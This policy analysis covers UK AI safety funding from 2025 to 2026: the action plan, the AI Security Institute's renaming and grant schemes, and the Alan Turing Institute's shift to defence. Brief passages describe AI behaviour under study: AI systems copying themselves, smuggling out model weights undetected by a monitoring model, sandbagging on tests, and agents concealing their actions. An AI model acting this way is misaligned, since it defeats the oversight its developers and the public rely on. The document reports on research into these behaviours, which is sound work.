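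DSIT responded on the same day in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). It agreed with 47 recommendations and partly agreed with two, on licensing British media for AI training and on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. For the remaining recommendation, on copyright, it pointed to a consultation.

The government often agreed to recommendations without committing to much. When Clifford called for a headhunting team as good as those of top AI firms, DSIT agreed to "consider how this could be achieved". DSIT was firmer on the Institute, saying it would confirm the Institute's funding in Spending Reviews, consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and make the Institute a statutory body, with its existence and duties set out in law.

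### Counting the safety recommendations

Two of the plan's 50 recommendations are mainly intended to study, test or reduce harm from AI systems. The count rises to six if it also includes recommendations that mention the Institute, safe AI or the security risks of AI, or that would give regulators more expertise in AI.

| No. | What Clifford recommended | Main reason he gave | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
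| 5 | Reduce the security and environmental risks of AI infrastructure | Give the UK a chance to sell solutions | Broad |
| 20 | Headhunt elite researchers, possibly for the Institute | Win a global competition for talent | Broad |
| 23 | Support and grow the Institute | Keep its world lead and the international influence this brings | Narrow |
| 25 | Fund regulators to improve their AI capabilities | Make regulators "fit for the age of AI" | Broad |
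| 26 | Include safe AI innovation in departments' guidance to regulators | Encourage safe adoption | Broad |
| 29 | Fund assurance tools and expand the Institute's grants | Increase trust and adoption | Narrow |

Recommendation 23 comes closest to what safety researchers would have asked for. Clifford wanted the Institute to "maintain and expand" its research on testing models, on the foundations of safety and on how society can withstand AI's effects. He also wanted the government to explain quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He thought any regulation should preserve the trust the Institute had built, presumably with the companies that let it test their models.

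Recommendation 29 matters more to universities. In it, Clifford proposed funding new tools for AI assurance (checking whether a system works as its maker claims), partly by expanding the Institute's systemic safety grants. The first round of those grants went mostly to university-led projects. DSIT agreed to "seek to prioritise" more money for them in later Spending Reviews.

Clifford said the government had to protect people from the most significant risks of AI and should consider the interests of marginalised groups in particular. He then warned against blocking "the path towards AI's transformative potential". He supported regulation mainly because clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, citing the growth of Britain's cyber security industry.

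Two other recommendations on regulators would have loosened controls. Recommendation 27 called for more sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. In recommendation 28, Clifford asked regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI grow. If that failed, he suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials that overrode the rules of individual sectors and would take on liability for the risks. Neither recommendation counts as safety under either rule, although a well-run trial can reveal dangers before a product goes on general sale.

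The trust argument affects which research looks useful. Research on testing a hospital's diagnostic tools directly supports adoption, but the Cambridge group's work on AI agents that conceal their actions is harder to defend on those grounds. If the researchers found that no existing monitor could reliably catch such agents, companies might reasonably adopt fewer AI agents.

### Did the launch leave out safety?

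A month after the launch, when the Institute changed its name, some news outlets reported that the government had stopped talking about safety. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated TechCrunch's claim that the January 2025 "Plan for Change" did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat".

The Starmer government had published the Plan for Change, its wider domestic programme, in December 2024. The outlets probably confused it with the launch of the action plan. In the press release for that launch, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the UK government promised that AI would "drive the Plan for Change". The release's four headline points were about growth, public services, data centres and private investment, and none was about safety.

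The claim is wrong about the action plan. The word "safety" appears 14 times, counting the Institute's name. "Threat" appears once, in a passage about software that detects threats for the police, and "harm" does not appear at all. Nine of the 14 uses of "safety" are in the first part, mostly in connection with the Institute. The second part, whose 19 recommendations deal with the adoption of AI by hospitals, schools, government offices and businesses, does not use the word, though Clifford did call there for "trustworthy" AI and careful evaluation of pilots. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* more accurately described the plan as "scarcely mentioning safety".

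Ministers' language was less balanced than Clifford's. *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025) began with a prison officer who had a stroke and whose doctors used AI to find the blood clot. The danger in that story was delay, which AI helped to reduce. Kyle complained that "blockers" had controlled public discussion for too long and held back growth in the sector. A critic in Just Security thought this sounded like American technology billionaires' complaints about regulation.

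In the plan's foreword, Kyle mentioned safety once, saying Britain had already provided global leadership on it. He now wanted the country to lead in seizing AI's opportunities.

### What the £2 billion was for

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) provided "over £2 billion" to carry out the plan in full. According to Highways Magazine, the money covers 2026/27 to 2029/30, the same four years as the Institute's £240 million. The Treasury gave a figure for each of three parts of the plan, and the last row of the table shows what remains of £2 billion after subtracting them.

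| Part of the plan | Sum over four years | Share of £2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | 25% |
| The Institute | £240 million | 12% |
| University courses and scholarships in AI | £48 million | 2% |
| Expansion of the AIRR and everything else | About £1.2 billion | 61% |

The Institute's share is slightly below 12% if the total is above £2 billion. The 12% leaves out any safety research that universities or companies do on the AIRR, and it includes money the Institute spends on managers and offices.

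In January 2026 Starmer wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expand computing capacity alone, but in the Treasury's figures up to £788 million of that was for the Institute, the Sovereign AI Unit and university training. Six months later, DSIT's annual report gave a figure of £1 billion for the AIRR.

The settlement does not mention university research on AI safety. Universities could still receive money through the Institute. If the Institute gave out £4 million a year, the size of its first open round, its grants would total £16 million over four years, less than 1% of the £2 billion.

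### The Institute's budget to 2029/30

In October 2025, DSIT published yearly research budgets for its main organisations and programmes (DSIT, 2025). They show that the Institute's £240 million was a cut. The second row below gives the estimated value of the Institute's money if prices rose by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target.

| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
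|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The Institute, in 2025/26 prices | 66 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

The Institute's budget falls by 9% in the first year, from £66 million to £60 million, and then stays at that level. By 2029/30 it would buy about 16% less than in 2025/26. Keeping up with inflation would take about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the Institute is due to receive.

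Of the nine budgets in DSIT's table, only the Institute's and the UK's contribution to European programmes shrink in 2026/27. DSIT attributed the European decrease partly to the end of a temporary scheme. For the Institute, it wrote only, in a footnote, that the funding reflects plans to "maintain current operations". DSIT had agreed to Clifford's request to expand the Institute's research.

In its review of the plan's first year, DSIT nevertheless wrote that it had given the Institute £240 million to "expand" its work. The budget does not provide for growth, though the Institute could do more with less if testing became cheaper or if it dropped other activities. Clifford recommended paying AI specialists in government at least 75% of private-sector rates. If those rates rise quickly, an Institute that follows his advice will have less left for computing and grants.

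The settlement was also slightly smaller than the Conservatives' promise of about £65 million a year, or £260 million over the same four years. However, that promise was conditional and had not yet been budgeted.

DSIT's figures could change, since the department reserved the right to move money between years and programmes. They also exclude contributions from other departments. In October 2026 the Burnham government added £120 million to the Institute's funding.

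UKRI's £38.6 billion for the same four years is about 160 times the Institute's £240 million, so UKRI could match the Institute's whole budget by spending 0.6% of its own on AI safety. A small change in UKRI's priorities could therefore do more for university safety researchers than a large increase in the Institute's grants. UKRI's yearly budget rises by 13%, or about 5% after inflation of 2% a year. These figures slightly overstate the rise because DSIT left a few programmes out of the 2025/26 budget figure.

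### The Sovereign AI Unit

The Sovereign AI Unit's budget of up to £500 million is about twice the Institute's and five times what ministers gave the Taskforce in 2023. Clifford proposed the unit in his final recommendation, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". He thought the market alone would not fund a British challenger to the leading companies, so the government would need to be more active, as Japan and Singapore were when they built up their industries in the 1960s.

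Under Clifford's proposal, the unit could invest in companies, find them sites for computing, give them access to public data, help them recruit abroad and introduce them to the security services. In return, it would seek a share of the profits for the UK and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. The unit could use that influence to promote safety, for example by investing only in companies that let the Institute test their models, but Clifford did not propose such a condition.

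DSIT established the unit in November 2025, and James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital became its chair. Most of the early projects DSIT reported were scientific, including computing time for a University of Cambridge model of materials and £8 million for data on how drugs bind to proteins. The unit has since offered start-ups a share of £100 million for work on public problems, including cyber and national security, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

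The unit's £500 million is a ceiling, and some of it will buy shares that the government could later sell at a profit or a loss. The Institute, by contrast, spends its £240 million budget on salaries, computing and research, and gets none of it back.

### Demoted or made permanent?

There is a good case that the Starmer government demoted safety. In 2023 Sunak treated extreme risks as a reason for government action in their own right. Clifford recommended safety work mostly because it would encourage adoption or increase Britain's influence, and Kyle treated safety leadership as something Britain had already achieved. The budgets reflected the same priorities, with large new sums for computing and companies and a small cut for the Institute.

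However, Donelan had already made the trust argument in April 2023 and again when the Institute opened. Kyle had also asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities, so it is hardly surprising that most of its measures were for growth. The plan still included the Institute, which a government that thought safety unimportant could have left out.

The Institute, which began as a temporary taskforce, also fared better than the £1.3 billion of computing and AI projects that Labour shelved in August 2024. By October 2025 it had its own line in a national research budget, alongside UKRI and the Met Office, with funding planned until March 2030. A researcher deciding whether to leave a university post for the Institute could therefore expect it to exist for several years.

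The budget figures suggest that the government secured the Institute's future but did not pay for it to grow, which puts the outcome between these two views. The government did less on the legal side of the promise. According to eWeek, Kyle had told technology companies soon after taking office that an AI bill would make the Institute an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described the Institute as a directorate of DSIT, and the government's review the following January did not mention the bill or the Institute's legal status.

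### Progress by 2026

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026) counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. DSIT was assessing its own commitments, some of which required only a plan or an update.

The Institute had tested 30 frontier models and hired technical staff through a new government recruitment team with people from companies such as Google DeepMind. Its researchers had presented ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people. DSIT also listed the Alignment Project, the Institute's international alignment research programme, as progress. DSIT, the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had begun a research programme on secure AI computing, which addressed part of recommendation 5.

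On assurance, DSIT reported a roadmap for independent checks, a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, whose first round was due to open in spring 2026. DSIT was considering spending some of the fund on testing assurance tools in its AI Adoption Hubs, so the money could serve adoption as well as safety. The Cambridge group might have a chance of funding if it could present its monitor as a product that companies using AI agents would want. DSIT did not report any expansion of the systemic safety grants, although Clifford had specifically recommended one.

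Regulators received £3.6 million to build up their AI expertise, and DSIT said the regulators would start reporting annually on how they were enabling safe innovation. The government had also asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, an economy-wide sandbox for products "that current regulation hinders". The proposed lab was close to the central body in recommendation 28.

In its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) placed the action plan under "growth and prosperity" and the Institute under "technology you can trust", next to children's safety online. The department's only published indicator for the second heading is the share of adults who have recently seen potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which was 66% in summer 2025. It does not measure the Institute's work. None of the department's ten principal risks at the end of March 2026 was about harm from advanced AI, although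 two were about the security of public services.

The report repeats the £240 million as "continued investment", but the tables in its financial review have no separate line for the Institute. They show that DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than planned on investment in 2025/26 because of the supercomputer project, but they don't show whether the Institute used its £66 million or how much of it went to universities.

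## What did the change from "Safety" to "Security" Institute do to the topics academics could get funded?

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and by the end of July it had launched two grant programmes open to alignment research. Its earlier programme, designed before the name change, had excluded most of that work. Researchers who study bias fared worse after the change, although the Institute had never given them much money.

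### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

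The Institute's partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research partnership. On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Anthropic, whose models the Institute tests, was therefore also helping with the government's plans for growth.

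The government said the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but in the same press release Kyle said its work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Institute's founding paper had listed biased answers among the things it would test for. Hogarth, who still chaired the Institute, supported Kyle's account and said the Institute had focused on security from the start.

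In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that its work did not "centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. This account was more accurate, since Hogarth had told peers in 2023 that national security risks came first.

On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He attributed the change partly to the public's expectations of such a body and partly to a clear rise, over 18 months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He had told the Institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had published them. He also said his department was dealing with bias in other ways.

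The end of the letter mattered most to alignment researchers. Kyle cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio and wrote that the risks might come not only from malicious people but also "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore this. The press release's examples were all of people using AI to do harm, so a researcher who read only that might have concluded that the Institute had dropped loss of control as a topic.

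### The research agenda under the new name

The Institute had not dropped it. A few months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six kinds of risk:

- Cyber misuse: people using AI to attack computer systems.
- Dual-use science: people misusing models that are highly capable at scientific work.
- Criminal misuse: people using AI to commit other crimes.
- Autonomous systems: AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight.
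- Societal resilience: risks that emerge as businesses, public services and individuals adopt AI widely.
- Human influence: AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

The Institute said it chose risks that governments have a role in addressing and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Bias is not on its list of risks, but the Institute added societal resilience as a research activity for 2025. This is a broad social subject that covers issues such as over-reliance on AI and changes in the labour market. Ministers began to describe the Institute's work more narrowly in the same year.

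The Institute's work on criminal misuse is an example of the change of emphasis in practice. The Institute worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. It reworded the questions many times, put them to several models and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The first tests used single written questions and measured only whether a model complied, not whether its advice would have worked.

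In its work on autonomous systems, the Institute built 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to smuggle out the numbers that make up a model while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. The Institute was also studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do. Both subjects fall within the field of the hypothetical Cambridge group that studies agents which conceal their actions.

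The human influence team studied one-sided emotional bonds between people and chatbots, among other things. It had surveyed more than a thousand people about human-like chatbots, and most of the UK respondents thought AI should avoid expressing emotions and disclose that it isn't human. The team also planned to find out whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still featured its study of how AI persuades people, and the institute was recruiting an engineering lead for the team.

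This is good evidence that research on AI's social effects survived the renaming. But it was mostly the Institute's own research, which helped academics elsewhere only if they could get grants for similar work. In June 2025 the AI Security Institute told grant applicants in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that the fund's priorities now followed the agenda more closely.

### Three calls for proposals

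The Institute opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024, four months before the renaming. It based them on a distinction between AI models and the society that uses them. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), its guidance for applicants, gives the example of misinformation. Researchers could apply for funding to help people trust legitimate content, but not to train a model to make fewer false statements. The Institute was also less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might be more than two to five years away.

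These two rules kept out most alignment research, even though the scheme had "AI safety" in its title. The Institute set them because, according to the FAQ for applicants, its own staff already worked on making models safer, and the grants were meant to extend its activities to society at large. It also hoped to discover researchers it knew little about or had underestimated.

Kyle's department launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, 19 days after the renaming. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, Feryal Clark, a minister for AI, said AI systems had to be secure and trusted before the country could benefit fully from them. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the four subjects as safeguards (measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model), control, alignment and societal resilience. Hogarth evidently still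 used the term "technical AI safety", and called alignment and human oversight two of its key open questions.

Applicants could also propose work outside the four subjects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* invited proposals on "other innovative topics" relevant to developing AI safely and securely. A government notice on Contracts Finder (2025) still included that invitation in July 2025.

The Alignment Project followed on 30 July. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants needed no background in the field. The institute's *Our priority research areas* divided the problem into questions for separate disciplines, so that an economist or a mathematician could find a place to start.

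| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Help society withstand the effects of frontier AI | Answer urgent questions in AI security and safety | Make advanced AI do what people intend, and keep it under control |
| Topics invited | Over-reliance on AI, AI agents, and risks in sectors such as health, law and finance | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | Alignment and control, from any discipline |
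| Topics excluded or less welcome | Changes to the models themselves; capabilities expected after more than about five years | None named, but proposals had to fit the Institute's remit | Work that does not contribute to alignment or control |
| Money at launch | £4 million, from £8.5 million announced | £5 million | Over £15 million |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
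| Who could apply | UK organisations, with up to 30% of the money going to partners abroad | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
| Main reasons given | Prepare society for the rapid spread of AI | Protect national security; increase trust and adoption | Keep control of more capable systems; increase trust and adoption |

Ministers' reasons for funding research changed more than the topics did. In March 2025 they justified work on overseeing AI systems by saying that public trust would increase adoption and growth. They made the same argument for alignment work in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but also warned that current methods for controlling AI would probably not be enough for more capable systems. Clifford had made a similar argument about trust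 in the AI Opportunities Action Plan a few weeks before the renaming.

The Institute also changed how it chose projects. EPSRC and Innovate UK had organised the reviews for the systemic grants. In the two later programmes, the Institute assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who helped improve the proposal before the final assessment. For the Alignment Project, a panel that did not include the sponsors then judged the applications, and each funder, including Anthropic and Amazon, could also score them by its own criteria.

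An academic new to alignment would probably welcome a sponsor's advice, but the sponsor may also steer the project towards the Institute's interests. AI companies may also prefer research that helps them build products over research that finds fault with them. UKRI's usual process gives funders fewer chances to shape a proposal.

### Three proposals judged against each call

Suppose three university teams each want to run a £200,000 project. The first would examine whether a language model that summarises benefit claims treats disabled people unfairly. The second would study people who come to depend on chatbots for company and advice. The third would study how people can check a model's work when its knowledge exceeds their own, for example by judging a debate between two models over an answer.

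The table estimates each team's chances of being within scope, based on the published terms.

| Proposal | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in welfare decisions | Yes, if the team studies how benefit offices use the model | Doubtful | No |
| Dependence on chatbots | Yes, if the team studies effects across society | Probably | Unlikely |
| Overseeing more capable models | No | Yes | Yes |

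The welfare team would have had its best chance of funding before the renaming. The systemic grants guidance mentions bias twice, as a danger in the emergency services and transport planning, and the FAQ invited work on how AI creates risks for particular sectors. The team would have had to study the benefit office, for instance by following what officials do with a misleading summary. A proposal to retrain the model to give fairer summaries would have been out of scope. A study of an older scoring formula would also have been out of scope, because the scheme was about frontier AI.

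Under the Challenge Fund, the same team could have argued that a benefits system that fails many claimants at once is not resilient, or relied on the invitation to propose other topics. But it would have been applying three weeks after ministers said the Institute would not focus on bias, and assessors wanted proposals that fitted the Institute's remit. For the Alignment Project, the team would have needed to refocus its study on how models depart from their instructions, using bias only as an example.

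The chatbot team would have lost less. Over-reliance on AI was a named topic in the systemic grants, and the model proposal in the guidance was a project on people who rely on chatbots for legal and medical advice. After the renaming, the Institute's agenda listed "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" under societal resilience, one of the Challenge Fund's four subjects. Emotional dependence was less suited to the fund, because the Institute's human influence team researches it, and that team's subject was not one of the four. For the Alignment Project, the chatbot team would have had to design a model that avoids encouraging dependence.

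The third team, by contrast, could not have applied for the systemic grants, because it wanted to change how people train and check models, and the models it worried about might be more than five years away. Both later programmes suited it, and under the Alignment Project it could have asked for five times as much.

The Cambridge group falls between the second and third teams. It could have applied for a systemic grant to design activity logs for AI agents, since the guidance covered how to build such tools. It could not have applied for one to retrain models not to hide things. From March 2025, it could propose either project.

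### The objection about bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and warned that a narrower approach could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. AI Now, a research institute in New York, had argued in 2024 that too much attention to hypothetical weapons made with AI distracted from how armed forces were already using it. By that reasoning, the AI Security Institute's new partnerships with defence and security bodies made it less likely to examine how the British state uses AI.

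Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the government's work on AI assurance. He could also have cited UKRI, whose responsible AI programmes had far more money for the subject than the Institute did. One of Responsible AI UK's three largest projects received about £3.5 million, nearly as much as the whole first round of systemic grants. Regulators already enforce the laws on discrimination and data protection, and the Institute has no enforcement powers.

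Kyle's reply was stronger in February 2025 than it is now. Responsible AI UK's money is running down, and its latest small grants averaged about £18,000. A researcher who could not apply to the Institute in 2026 therefore had fewer alternatives than Kyle suggested in his letter.

Access to models is a harder problem than money, because most universities and regulators do not get the early access that AI companies give the Institute. If the Institute doesn't check those models for bias before release, probably nobody outside the companies will. The Institute could have kept a small team to check for bias without giving up its work on weapons.

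The loss in grants was smaller. None of the 20 projects in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* has bias, fairness or discrimination in its title, and the Institute invited applications for them before it was renamed. The closest was a project on using AI ethically in the public sector, led by the University of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University. Others, such as Ulster University's study of AI agents in judicial decisions, may well have also looked at bias.

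### What was already planned

The renaming cannot explain the choice of those 20 projects. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) scheduled final decisions for mid-January 2025 and the start of funding for 5 February, nine days before Kyle's announcement. The Institute published the list under its new name and kept the projects on workers, public services and privacy.

The new name also doesn't explain why the systemic grants were about society and the later ones more about models. The Institute had said the first programme would complement its own research on models. When it opened that research to outsiders, alignment and control were obvious subjects, because loss of control had been in its remit since 2023. The Institute probably also began planning the Challenge Fund before the renaming, since the 19 days that followed were very little time to design a £5 million programme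 and agree its terms.

Ministers and officials had other reasons to fund alignment in 2025, so the UK government might well have paid for a programme like the Alignment Project whatever the Institute was called. When the project opened, Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, called alignment urgent and short of resources. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

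Some changes do seem to have come with the new name. Ministers announced the criminal misuse team and the statement on bias as part of the renaming, and they described later grants in terms of security, trust and growth. The statement may also have discouraged academics from applying, since a lecturer with time for only one application would sensibly choose a funder that had not just ruled out their main interest. The published figures do not include applications that were never submitted.

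What happened to the second round of systemic grants is less clear. The Institute had told applicants that the first round would identify promising ideas for larger grants, and about £4.5 million of the announced money was left after the first 20 projects. By mid-2025 the Institute's grants page listed the systemic programme as closed and did not mention a second phase. In January 2026 DSIT reported no expansion.

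The Challenge Fund's £5 million is close to the £4.5 million that remained, though this may be a coincidence. The fund was the next open competition after the systemic grants, but it covered different topics and accepted applicants from around the world. A university group with a promising first project on AI in local government could apply again only if it could present the work as societal resilience.

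### Alignment money after the renaming

The Challenge Fund attracted more than a hundred applications in its first three months. After complaints, the Institute began paying winners monthly instead of when they finished. The £5 million is the amount ministers announced. The Institute does not seem to have published the total it awarded, so universities may have received a different amount.

Far more is known about the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7%, similar to that of the systemic grants. Irving wrote that the Institute had found about 100 very promising applications but needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them.

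New partners covered much of the gap. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported total funding of about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other partners included Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic funders. UKRI and ARIA had supported the project from the start. Across 60 projects, the total averages about £450,000 each, more than twice the largest systemic grant and close to UKRI's average.

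Open funding for alignment had grown, but much of the growth was not British public money. OpenAI alone provided about a fifth of the total. The published figures do not show how much the Institute contributed, or whether the total includes the £5 million of computing credits that Amazon offered at the launch.

Nor did all the money stay in the UK. The projects came from eight countries, and the three the Institute chose to describe all have North American leaders:

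- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can follow.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method of training that may make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

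Bengio was also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though the Institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

UK universities would have needed about 13% of the £27 million to match the £3.4 million their projects could have received from the systemic grants. They may have won much more, since the UK has many strong groups in the relevant subjects. But only UK-based organisations could lead projects under the systemic grants, while after the renaming British groups had to compete with Stanford and MIT for the Institute's money.

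The growth also stopped sooner than the government had indicated. When it announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer, but the round did not open. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Several people who had run the programme left that year. Irving and two members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution, a non-profit that will do much of its alignment research in Berkeley, California. More of the Institute's researchers planned to join them. Their departure may help explain why the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out in the first round had no second round to enter, since the sponsors who worked with applicants needed to know the field well. The Institute was still recruiting for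 its alignment team in October 2026.

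## How far could ministers redirect the Alan Turing Institute and ARIA?

In July 2025 Kyle told the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, to concentrate on defence and national security. Its leaders agreed about six weeks later, although the institute is an independent charity and Kyle could not order it to. Ministers have less influence over ARIA, which committed £59 million to one AI safety programme. But ARIA's own managers have changed that programme's plans twice, and the programme now concentrates on cyber security.

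### The Turing's £100 million

EPSRC and five universities set up the Turing in 2015, and eight more universities joined in 2018. It employs its own researchers and brings academics from different universities together on projects. In the March 2024 Budget, Sunak's government gave it £100 million over five years to apply AI to health, the environment and defence.

The Alan Turing Institute receives public funding through EPSRC. EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) records that a review panel recommended a further five years of funding. UKRI reported that Kedar Pandya of EPSRC praised the Turing's "excellent work" and expected its next phase to contribute to the government's priorities. The award is worth about £20 million a year, which is only about 3% of EPSRC's core budget, but the Turing would struggle to replace it.

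### Kyle's letter and the Turing's reply

Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, that AI was "critical" to national security and that this should be at the core of the Turing's activities. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he also suggested new leadership to suit its "renewed purpose". Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes his view that the Turing's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

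In the letter, Kyle made future government funding depend on the Turing adopting his vision, according to National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to 'shift focus towards defence and security'*. He also warned that the government could review the institute's long-term funding in 2026, two years into a five-year award.

A few days later, Feryal Clark told Parliament that the Turing was "an independent organisation" and was handling the change internally (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute was legally independent, but its trustees would have risked its main source of income by refusing the change.

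On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Times Higher Education also reported that health and environmental research would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of charitable and private funders.

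Innes announced her resignation in September. Gurr left in April 2026 to chair the Competition and Markets Authority. George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies, became chief executive that year.

*UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports Williamson's plan to make "national resilience" the main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. Williamson also doubted claims that AI could wipe out humanity, and had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some people in the industry quote. Sunak had used such warnings in 2023 to justify spending on safety. A Turing researcher who wants to study loss of control may now do better to present it as a threat to power stations or hospitals.

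### How much of the upheaval was Kyle's doing?

Computer Weekly attributed the removal of 78 projects from the Turing's portfolio to Kyle's letter, which probably overstates his influence. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* describes projects that the Turing would close, complete or spin out, so some of the 78 had finished or moved elsewhere.

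The Turing had also begun to shrink before Kyle sent his letter. In October 2024 it started a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 of its 440 staff. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) announced a "smaller number of projects with the potential for greater impact". Kyle's letter probably had more effect on which projects survived than on the decision to have fewer of them.

Staff had been protesting for months by then. In December 2024, 93 of them told the board they had no confidence in the institute's executives, citing the redundancies, the lack of direction and concerns about diversity. In summer 2025, with about 50 jobs at risk, staff complained to the Charity Commission about the Turing's governance and internal culture. They also accused Kyle of threatening to withdraw its funding. The commission gave the trustees formal advice in March 2026 and closed the case without a statutory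 inquiry.

Staff and ministers both thought the Turing's leadership was failing, but staff thought redundancies would put the institute at risk, while ministers thought it was doing too many things. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, wanted it to move from "a broad portfolio of projects" to a more focused model (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). A hostile UnHerd article (2025) said critics blamed the Turing for having little impact on British AI and for failing to prepare the government for major advances. It dismissed the staff's complaints as coming from people whose projects had lost out in a funding squeeze.

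A UKRI review in April 2026 supported part of the government's case. It found that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", though it also found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that the reviewers wanted a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core".

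These findings are good evidence of poor management but weaker evidence that moving to defence was the right remedy, since the institute could improve its management and keep working on health. The review also came nine months after Kyle changed what the government wanted, so the Turing could have followed its 2024 priorities faithfully and still scored badly on "strategic alignment".

Under UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, Williamson had until September 2026 to produce a plan for independent assessors to examine. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress".

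### Who kept their support?

The Turing does not seem to have published a list of the 78 projects, so the best evidence on particular groups comes from its stated priorities and from grants that other bodies fund.

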